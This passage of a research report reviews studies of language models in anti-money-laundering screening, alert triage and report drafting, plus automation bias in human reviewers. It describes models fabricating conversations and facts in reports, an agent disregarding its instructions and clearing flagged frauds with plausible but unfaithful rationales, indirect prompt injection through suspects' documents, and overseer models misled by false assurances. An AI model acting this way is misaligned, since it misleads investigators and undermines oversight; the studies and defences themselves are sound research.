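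Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested whether language models do better at this screening. They work at the Federal Reserve Board but write in their own names. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical entry, a random entry, a variant with the same meaning, and a similar entry with a different meaning. GPT-4o helped write the last two, and the researchers checked them. Eight other language models then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

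Compared with the best fuzzy method, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false alarms and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller ones produced 80% fewer false alarms and found as many true matches. These figures are averages over thresholds from 80 to 95. The threshold made little difference to the language models because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100. However, half of the pairs were true matches, whereas almost none of a bank's alerts are, so a bank can't use these results to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

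Allen and Hatfield measured how long each method took, but not what it cost in dollars. The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, and fuzzy matching took seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, a larger model would take 75 minutes to check one customer against 10,000 names in sequence. They therefore tried a cascade, in which the system accepts identical strings and fuzzy scores above 98, rejects scores below 45, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy. They chose the cut-offs after looking at the same data, so the cascade might do worse on new names.

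The study left out the names of individuals, which are harder to match because the same Arabic or Russian name can have many spellings in the Latin alphabet. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports an F1 of up to 99.0% for language models that match sanctions records, compared with 91.3% for an older rule-based system. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports that the models' errors in *OpenSanctions Pairs* mostly involved names from other scripts and small discrepancies, such as a date off by one.

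Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, gave three language models the job of a junior analyst. The test used 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 of whom were people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, often with a different spelling or a slightly wrong date of birth. A fuzzy search raised the alerts. The models could clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the customer and the listed person had two different names, and they had to escalate the rest.

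A simple rule that compared only the dates escalated 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000. The models escalated fewer, 0.6 to 16.9 per 1,000, mainly because they could tell similar surnames apart. But they also cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had set off an alert, and each of those clearances would be a sanctions breach.

Before the experiment, Huyut registered a safety test, which the models would pass if their miss rate was convincingly less than two percentage points above the rule's. They passed, but Huyut then found that a programming error had given 21 of the listed people dates of birth that really conflicted with the list, so the rule had correctly cleared them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and all three models failed the test.

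The three models made different errors. One treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, despite instructions not to. Another treated typing errors and changes in word order as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, the third described the name and date correctly but still cleared the alert. A reviewer who read only its reasons in those cases would have found nothing wrong with them.

Huyut suggests that ordinary software should compare the dates and the language model should judge only the names, though the experiment didn't test this combination. People should check a sample of the alerts that the model clears, because the dangerous errors are there. The fuzzy search had already missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, including 31% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, and no model could correct those misses because they produced no alerts.

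### Tying claims to sources

Software can easily detect when a model's decision contradicts its stated reasons. It is harder to check whether those reasons are true and whether they influenced the decision. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) try to test both in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*.

Before the language model starts, other software assembles an evidence bundle, a small set of records with an ID for each. For the repair shop, the bundle might contain the rule that raised the alert, a list of deposits, notes from when the owner opened the account, the bank's guidance on money orders, and a similar past case. The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite at least one record in every paragraph of its explanation. It must also list the evidence against its recommendation and any missing evidence.

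A program then checks that the cited records exist and that the amounts and dates match them. If the explanation gives a total of $28,000 but the deposits add up to $26,000, the program sends the explanation back with a note of the error, and the model tries again.

An accurate citation can still be decorative, meaning that the model would have made the same recommendation without it. Torres and colleagues test for this with counterfactual checks, which change the case and run the model again. One kind of check removes a record. If the model cites six envelopes with the same return address as its reason for escalating the shop, the system deletes that record, and the model should stop citing it and reassess its recommendation. The other kind changes a fact, for example by giving the shop a long history of mail-order sales, to test whether the model still recommends escalation. A set of rules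 or a simple scoring model determines whether the change should matter.

The table compares a language model alone with one that has an evidence bundle, and with the full system.

| Measure | Model alone | With evidence bundle | With bundle and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited records that exist (citation validity) | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sentences whose cited records contain the stated facts (evidence support) | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
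| Appropriate response when a key record is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Wrong amounts, dates or order of events | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Invented bank policies | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Precision on escalation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Recall on escalation | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| F1 on escalation | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The bundle accounts for most of the improvement in citations, and the counterfactual checks help most with decorative citations. Even with both, the model failed to respond properly in about a quarter of the tests that removed a key record.

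The system's decisions are much weaker than its citations. Of every 100 alerts the full system escalated, 47 were harmless, and it failed to escalate a quarter of all suspicious alerts. It still did slightly better than the best classifier in the comparison, which had an F1 of 0.56.

One reason for the gap is that a high citation validity score is easy to get. The program rejects citations of records that don't exist, so a score near 1 is almost guaranteed. Evidence support is a stricter measure, but it only measures whether the names and numbers in a sentence appear in the records it cites. Suppose the model writes that the shop deposited forty money orders worth $26,000, that the buyers live in a dozen states, and that the owner described the business as walk-in repairs. All three claims are true and correctly cited, but they fit a mail-order business as well as a fraud ring. A record that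 could show which it is, such as the shop's new website, may be missing from the bundle, and checking the citations won't reveal that.

These results also come from synthetic data. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts and 16 million transactions, which a statistical model generated from the confidential records of the Danish bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy documents themselves and generated the notes on past cases. They don't name the language models they used, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and they didn't have investigators review the explanations. They recommend that a bank first run such a system in the background on its own past alerts.

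Counterfactual checks take extra runs of the model, so Torres and colleagues would use them only on risky or ambiguous alerts. They would also restrict who can see the results, because a list of the smallest changes that would make a case look harmless would help a money launderer even more than an investigator.

### Drafting the report

A suspicious activity report identifies the subject, the dates and type of activity, and the filing firm. Its narrative explains who did what, when, where and how. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked them to write the narrative. This worked for simple cases, but in cases with several suspects, overlapping crimes or long transaction histories, the models invented conversations, transactions and notes, even when the instructions forbade it. Correcting the drafts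 took as much time as the models had saved. Both models are now several generations old, and the researchers give no error counts for this test, so it is hard to say how much better a current model would do.

Their own system, Co-Investigator AI, first turns the raw records into structured summaries. A privacy filter masks names and other sensitive details before anything reaches an outside language model. Classifiers estimate which crimes the case might involve. A planning agent then chooses from seven specialist agents, which look for things like unusual payment volumes, risky countries, suspicious messages or signs that someone has taken over an account. It would probably send the repair shop's case to the agent for payment volumes, because of the forty deposits in three weeks. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A writing agent combines the findings into a draft, the privacy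 filter restores the names, and an investigator edits the result. The system stores the edits and uses them in later drafts.

Before the investigator starts, a compliance agent checks the draft. It compares the amounts, dates, places and identities with the structured records, and looks for findings by the specialist agents that the draft omits or contradicts. It also checks whether the draft covers what regulators require, and uses a language model to judge whether the story is coherent. It reports any problems to the investigator.

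This should catch many careless errors, but the check relies on the same records as the draft. If the software that reads the deposits skips one of the forty money orders, the draft will give the wrong total and the check won't catch it. If no agent searched for the return address, the check can't detect that the draft is missing what a search would have found. Naik and colleagues don't report how many errors the compliance agent catches.

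The researchers asked six experienced investigators at one financial technology company to rate the drafts. The average ratings were 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The researchers divided these scores by five and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time. But the 61% figure is based on opinion, and the researchers report no measured times. By the same arithmetic, a draft with the lowest possible rating would have saved 20%. The ratings suggest that the investigators found the drafts usable but in need of work.

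### A draft about the repair shop

Suppose a model writes this about the shopkeeper:

> The customer runs a walk-in phone repair shop. Over three weeks, he deposited forty money orders totaling $26,000 from buyers in twelve states who have no connection to the business. He then wired most of the funds to an associate. When the bank contacted him, he could not explain the deposits.

The numbers are right, and it reads like a competent report. But nobody contacted the shopkeeper, and nothing in the file identifies the person who received the wires as an associate. The invented conversation is the more serious error because the legal test depends on whether there is a reasonable explanation, and this sentence implies that someone asked the shopkeeper for one and didn't get it. That could lead the BSA officer to file a report on an honest man.

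The claim that the buyers have no connection to the business is a subtler mistake. The bank found no earlier dealings between them and the shop, but they could be new customers. The description "walk-in" may be out of date, since it comes from what the owner said when he opened the account.

The draft also leaves out that six of the envelopes had the same return address, which would strengthen the case, and that the shop had years of ordinary card payments, which would put the deposits in context. It gives no names or account numbers for the people who received the wires, although the police would probably start there. Omissions like these are harder to spot than inventions because there is no sentence to check.

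Software can check the dates and add up the forty money orders, so the reviewer's time is better spent on claims about conversations, relationships and motives. The reviewer should check each of these claims against the original record. The reviewer also needs a list of the agent's searches. If the agent never searched for a website or compared the serial numbers on the money orders, someone should do so before anyone decides the case. If the agent found something relevant, the reviewer should check that the draft includes it, because the agents in AMLBench often retrieved evidence and then left it out.

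Finally, the reviewer has to look for an innocent explanation and test it. Forty invoices for refurbished phones are less convincing than they once were, because criminals can now use generative AI to make fake ones, as Federal Reserve Financial Services warns. Torres and colleagues also note that untrusted documents can contain hidden instructions to the model that reads them. The reviewer should compare the invoices with something the shopkeeper doesn't control, such as the delivery company's tracking records.

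## How reliable is a language model when it decides the case?

A bank that already uses a language model to gather evidence and draft reports could also let the model decide the case. This would save the most reviewer time, because nobody would have to read the file. But the bank already has a classifier that costs almost nothing to run, so the model needs to decide cases better than the classifier does.

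### An agent against its own classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, made this comparison on PaySim, a synthetic dataset of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, of which 0.13% are fraudulent. Sharma first removed the sender's balances from the data because a quirk of the simulator made frauds easy to identify from them. The sender's balance changed by almost exactly the transaction amount in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate transactions. A classifier that exploited this difference ranked frauds almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.998 out of 1. Without the balances, average precision fell to 0.77. Studies that keep those balances probably overstate how well their methods work.

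The investigation agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. It handled borderline transactions, which the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, and had four tools for retrieving evidence:

- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score and the five features that influenced it most
- the links between the sender, the recipient and other accounts
- the distance to the two most similar known frauds and the two most similar legitimate transactions

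The agent had to consult at least two of these and finish within eight rounds. It then gave a verdict of "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with a written explanation.

Sharma tested the agent on 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate transactions. The agent was right in 39 cases (65.0%). The classifier alone was right in 43 (71.7%) when every score of 0.5 or more was counted as fraud.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
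|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 37 | 6 |
| Classifier wrong | 2 | 15 |

In all eight disagreements, the classifier flagged the transaction and the agent cleared it. If each of the agent's changes were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split between right and wrong changes at least as uneven as six to two would happen about 29% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that the agent is worse than the classifier, but it gives no reason to think it is better.

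One of the six errors was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 through an account that had received money from nine senders. The classifier scored it 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It then cleared the transaction because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. It gave the same reason in the other seven disagreements, although its instructions were to treat the classifier's score as the strongest signal.

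The agent also had no independent evidence, because all four tools drew on the data and classifier that had produced the score. An agent that could check whether the repair shop has a website might do better.

The agent could have escalated any of the 60 cases, but never did. After seeing the results, Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person if the agent contradicts a classifier score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But Sharma designed and tested it on the same cases, and it missed the other four cases in which the agent wrongly overruled the classifier. Escalating all eight disagreements would have caught all six of these errors, so disagreement is a good reason to escalate a case. However, the agent made 15 of its 21 errors in cases where the classifier was wrong too, so agreement between them is a poor reason to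 close a case.

One run of one model on simulated data can show how a model might fail, but not how often it would fail that way at a bank. The equal split between frauds and legitimate transactions is a particular problem because only about 0.18% of PaySim's borderline transactions are fraudulent. The agent cleared six of the 30 frauds and two of the 30 legitimate transactions after the classifier had flagged them. If those rates held for 100,000 borderline transactions, the agent would miss 36 more frauds than the classifier but raise about 6,700 fewer false alarms. At the invented bank's $5,000 per miss and $25 per review, the extra misses would cost $180,000 and the avoided reviews would save about $167,000. The estimated saving is based on only two cases, so the agent could easily do much better or much worse than the classifier in practice.

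### Knowing when the evidence is enough

Llama 3.3 is old, and newer models might make better decisions. Fu and colleagues tested the much stronger GPT-6 Astra on real thefts, but the agent had to trace money rather than judge a customer. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) comes closer to the bank's problem, although its cases are accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. It tests whether a model can tell when the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. Official investigators often decide that it isn't and report the cause as undetermined.

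The model started with a short brief, a few records and a list of neutral titles for the rest. It could request more records over up to 15 turns. It then had to either state the cause or leave the case open and explain what was missing. In 41 of the main test's 64 cases, the official investigators had not determined the cause.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 cases, but it also declared the cause established in 17 of the 41 undetermined cases. One of these involved a small plane that hit trees on take-off. A later test had found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were missing. Gemini wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but still declared the cause established.

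Bi and colleagues also took 23 cases with a known cause and deleted the records that supported the conclusion. As a control, they deleted the same number of other records. Gemini still reached a conclusion in 93% of the cases without the supporting records, compared with 100% in the control. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was much lower without the supporting records, at 35% compared with 83% in the control. However, the test favored GPT-6 Sol because the deleted records were the ones it had cited earlier. Some of the remaining records may also have been enough to support a conclusion.

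A high score on such a test can be misleading. Some agencies in the data usually determine a cause and others rarely do. A rule that used only the kind of source a case came from, and none of the evidence, averaged 83% across the two kinds of case, while Gemini averaged 79%. Similarly, if almost all the alerts from one of a bank's rules are harmless, a model that had learned only to dismiss those alerts would look like a good investigator.

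Training can make a model more cautious. Bi and colleagues trained a small model on example investigations, after which it left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open but reached a conclusion in only 45% of the cases where it should have. Further training that rewarded only the right decision raised that share to 81%, and the model still left 85% of the undetermined cases open. After this stage, however, its conclusions depended less on the supporting records. Prompts alone did little to change the untrained model's tendency to close cases.

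These rates don't apply directly to suspicious activity reports, because a bank needs only a reason to suspect, not an established cause, to file one. But closing the repair shop's alert requires concluding that the deposits have a reasonable explanation. A model that settles too early on "he now sells refurbished phones" could close the case without evidence for that claim.

### Why a good rationale proves little

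A rationale is accurate if it states true facts about the case, and faithful if it gives the reasons that led to the verdict. A language model generates its rationale the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the rationale is faithful.

Gabani summarises two lines of research on whether models' explanations reflect how they reach their answers. In one, the explanations differed sharply from attributions, which are outside estimates of how much each input affected the output. Attributions can be wrong too, so a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. In the other, researchers edited the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, and in some cases the final prediction did not change to match. The deletion tests by Bi and colleagues raise a similar doubt. If a model reaches the same conclusion after the best evidence for it is removed, a rationale that cites this evidence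 may not explain the verdict.

A faithful rationale can also describe a bad reason. Sharma's agent probably did clear transactions because they resembled legitimate ones, since it gave that reason in every disagreement. Its rationales helped Sharma find the flaw, but only after comparison with the true labels had shown which verdicts were wrong. A bank that read the rationales without checking outcomes would have found eight coherent explanations and might have concluded that the agent was correcting the classifier.

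The wording of a rationale can also mislead. For example, "The invoices show that he sells phones by mail" claims more than "the invoices are consistent with mail-order sales". Bi and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to grade the answers, and it marked 91% of Gemini's as presenting something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers and marked 55%. The exact rate is uncertain, but both estimates are high enough that the reviewer should check confident statements against the evidence.

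### Text written by the suspect

Case files contain text that the suspect wrote, such as payment references, emails, invoices and the shop's website. A language model receives this text along with the bank's instructions and may follow an instruction hidden in the suspect's text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead AI agents in this way. They succeeded against all 13 models, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a suspect normally can't, so the success rate against a bank could be lower, but an offender with many accounts can make many attempts. Buying a more capable model may not solve the problem, because resistance depended more on the model's family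 and training than on its general ability.

A bank should therefore assume that some attempts will succeed and limit the damage they can do. A model that reads the suspect's documents should not have the power to close the case or release a payment. It also needs access only to the records relevant to the case. Gabani cites reported incidents in which data leaked through an assistant that had its user's authority. At a bank, that data could include confidential reports about other customers.

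The bank can also keep the suspect's text away from the model that makes the recommendation. For example, separate software could copy the date, buyer and amount from each invoice into fixed fields and pass on only those. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment on computer code in which isolating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. But the free text may contain the best clue, so a person should be able to open the original invoice.

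Past cases need similar care if the model searches them for comparisons. Text written by an offender could be stored with a closed case and influence the model's advice on a later one, which is a form of retrieval poisoning. Gabani found no study that tested a complete fraud-review process against several kinds of attack, so it is unclear how well these defences would work together.

### Can a second model check the first?

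A bank could use a second model to approve or reject the first one's recommendation. This would be cheaper than a human review, but if both models read the same file, the second would also lack any evidence the first didn't retrieve. An invoice designed to mislead the first model could also mislead the second. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that even when the file contains everything needed to spot an error, the second model may reject too many sound recommendations or approve too many flawed ones.

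In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as overseers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's requirements or failed one. The overseer read review excerpts and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Some recommendations came with a procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. The most elaborate version included a false claim that the assistant had double-checked the unmet requirement.

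Despite these claims, the overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the trace. But the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58% to 96%. It rose less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Part of the problem was that the excerpts didn't identify the restaurants they described. When Chen and colleagues added labels, Qwen's error rate with the most elaborate trace fell from 96% to 65%. A bank can easily do the same by labeling every record in the file with the account and person it concerns. Qwen's confidence didn't help identify the remaining errors. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when the model rightly accepted one.

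More suspicion can still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half the recommendations are bad, a detailed trace is worthwhile only if accepting a bad one does at least about 15 times as much harm. If only a tenth were bad, the threshold would be about 135 times at the same rates.

The overseers may have missed so few bad restaurants because the evidence against each one was in plain view. Liu and Gao gave models a harder task, auditing computer code for security flaws with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes contained false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others contained false warnings that an existing check was missing.

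False assurances cut the share of real flaws that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups. This is probably because a warning prompts the model to look for the problem, while an assurance prompts it to move on. One DeepSeek model disputed a false warning in 80% of its answers, but a false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check unless asked.

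In a bank's file, the equivalents are statements like "identity verified", "no adverse news found" and "the invoices match the deposits". The bank should have these checked before a second model relies on them. Liu and Gao tested this kind of check on code. A separate call to the model compared each note with the code and listed the contradicted notes for the auditor. On new code with false assurances, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. A Qwen model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

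Changing the instructions helped less reliably. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code but only about 8 points on another, and the smaller gain could again be chance. A bank that tunes a prompt on a few dozen old cases should therefore test it on others before relying on it. Bank files are also harder to check than code, because reading the code shows whether a safety check is present, while matching invoices may be fake.

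### Missing measurements

Gabani's survey also looked for the figures a bank would need before putting a language model into live use. None of the 18 fraud and investigation sources reported calibration, and none gave a clean figure for latency (the time each decision takes) or for the cost in dollars per decision. One source gave the running time for a whole batch, and another counted tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

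Even an accurate model can be too slow to use. The largest reasoning model in Liu and Gao's experiment took about six minutes per call. That delay hardly matters for a suspicious activity report due in 30 days. But a Brazilian bank may hold a daytime instant payment for at most 30 minutes, so one call would use a fifth of that time, and an agent that made six calls in a row would miss the deadline.

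Token use can vary widely from case to case. In tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used from about 90,000 to 7.1 million tokens per case, with an average of 1.7 million. A budget based on a few simple cases could therefore be far too low. Without calibration, "not fraud" could mean a 0.1% chance of fraud or a 10% chance. At the invented bank's costs, only a case with a 0.1% chance should be closed without review.

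The evidence is somewhat better in research on content moderation, where four of 14 sources include data on efficiency or cost. One livestreaming platform ran a live experiment with a small classifier that had learned from a larger model, and views of unwanted streams fell by 6% to 8%.

The contrast between the fields may partly reflect how Gabani searched. The last update included a targeted search for moderation systems in live use, but no equally targeted search for speed and cost in fraud detection. Gabani also classified the sources alone, the counts stop at May 2026, and the survey covers little traditional bank fraud. Banks and vendors may have better figures that they keep private, partly because publishing them could help criminals.

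Some evidence comes from live use, but with the model in a more modest role. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month in which three analysts used a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The language model explained the alerts and the analysts gave the verdicts. The analysts reported that the explanations reduced mental effort and drew attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor, but these opinions don't establish whether their decisions improved. Torres and colleagues also see more value in helping investigators decide than in better classification alone.

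If a bank still wants a model to decide cases, Sharma recommends comparing its decisions with those of the simplest alternative, such as the classifier's own threshold. The bank should use past cases with known outcomes, include a realistic share that deserved action, and count misses and false alarms separately. If 4% of alerts deserve action, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 40 such alerts, so the bank would need a sample of several thousand to measure the miss rate with any precision.

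## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A bank can have a reviewer check each recommendation a language model makes, but this helps only if the reviewer notices when the recommendation is wrong. In experiments, people, including experts, often miss wrong recommendations, though how often varies widely. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. None of the experiments below tested bank investigators, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would happen at a bank.

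### Bad advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) defines using terms from earlier research. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgement to follow the system's wrong advice. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system didn't flag it.

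A reviewer could make either error in the repair shop case. Suppose the reviewer thinks the owner has probably started selling phones by mail, but recommends a report after reading in the model's draft that the owner couldn't explain the deposits. Nobody had asked the owner about them, so the reviewer has acted on an unfounded claim, which is a commission error. The reviewer would make an omission error if the draft left out the return address that six of the envelopes share and the reviewer therefore never looked at the envelopes.

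Omission errors can be very common. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of radiologists who read mammograms with AI support. They detected a median of 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, down from 71%. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. They seem to have treated the lack of a warning as a reason to search less carefully.

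Bad advice from a colleague can do similar harm. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If a bank replaced the model's summaries with a junior analyst's, reviewers might therefore still trust them too much.

### Experiments on wrong suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 2,784 participants, mostly ordinary online workers. Each participant saw ten tables, each with one greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly taken from a company report, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

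Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. How many errors they caught depended on the type:

- 82% of slips such as two confused digits
- about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions
- 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen

Software can catch most errors of the first two types in a bank's file. The third type is more like the claim that the forty buyers have no connection to the repair shop, which misinterprets correct numbers. The participants did worst on this type, where a bank would most need a person. But the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors the participants would have made anyway.

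*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that even very experienced radiologists were less accurate when they were given a wrong suggestion. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

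A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a larger benefit from experience. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI support. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on it, based on 30 readings per group. It also includes the mammography results.

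| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

A pathology experiment produced a much lower figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been correct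 alone switched to the wrong side of 25%, as the AI had.

In another 29 estimates, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. So a tool can improve people's estimates on average without improving the decisions that depend on them. A bank that measures only how close its reviewers' risk ratings are to the truth could miss this.

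### Why do the figures differ so much?

The figures differ partly because the 45.5% covers only mammograms with wrong suggestions, while the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The very experienced radiologists lost 36.8 percentage points on the 30% of mammograms with wrong suggestions, which is equivalent to about 11% of all their ratings. For the inexperienced radiologists, the equivalent is 18%.

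The studies also used different baselines. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' results after wrong suggestions with their results after right ones. The right suggestions probably helped, so the drop includes the loss of that help as well as the harm from bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues compared each expert's assisted estimate with the same expert's earlier one. This isolates the harm better, but people don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the 38 experts' changes might have happened without the AI.

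Reviewers' motivation may matter too, since people who earn money by finishing tasks quickly have little reason to question a suggestion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Where studies of that kind did find bias, it was much weaker.

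The mammography result doesn't fit this explanation well, because rating mammograms is part of a radiologist's job. Perhaps ten correct suggestions in a row had convinced the radiologists that the system was reliable. Beck and colleagues tested a similar idea by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people judged the rest, but three examples may be too few. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the mammography system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

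Bank investigators are experts doing their real job, which should help. But if a bank closes the easy alerts automatically, its investigators get the ambiguous ones. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people often rely more on AI advice when a case has no extreme values to settle it, when the evidence conflicts, or when there are more variables to consider. So the bank can't assume its own rate is nearer 7% than 50%.

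### When reviewers ignore good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than people overall. Distrust may also carry over from one product to the next. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a senior radiologist says that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust new AI as a result.

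This is a serious risk for a bank because most of its alerts are false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed 24 harmless alerts for every one that warranted a report learns to give alerts little weight. If the bank then introduces a much better classifier but puts its alerts in the same queue, the reviewer may keep dismissing them at the old rate.

Some scepticism is useful. In the emissions experiment, participants with more negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly because more than half of the figures were wrong. The trade-off could be different with a more accurate system. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 15% of good recommendations, while a trusting colleague catches 60% and rejects 5%. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong,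 the sceptic catches ten more errors but rejects 95 more good recommendations. At the invented bank's prices, catching ten more errors could still justify the extra rejections if the errors were misses, but not if they were false alarms that someone else would have dismissed anyway.

### Is the pair better than either alone?

In the largest review of how people and AI perform together, which covers 106 experiments, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024, as summarized in *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Banks often assume that a reviewer and a model together will do better than either alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference either way. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to improve when creating content, which suggests that drafting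 a report is a safer use of the pair than choosing a disposition.

Working together also usually beat both people and the AI alone when the people were more accurate to begin with. Adding a person to a more accurate AI usually made its decisions worse. People may overrule such an AI too often, or in the wrong cases.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiment is an example of the second situation. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an early language model behind ChatGPT, and knew it was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time with the model. They would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave, since it was right 75% of the time on its own.

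A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still save a bank money by catching a few expensive misses, which these figures count the same as any other error. To judge whether the reviewer is useful, the bank needs to know which errors the reviewer corrects and which ones the reviewer adds.

Averages across a team can also hide harm to its best members. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which older cancer-detection software lowered sensitivity by 14.5 percentage points for the six readers who were best at telling cancers from harmless cases, while raising it by 1.6 points for the readers who were worst. If a bank's best investigators do worse with a new assistant, it might be better to let them work without it.

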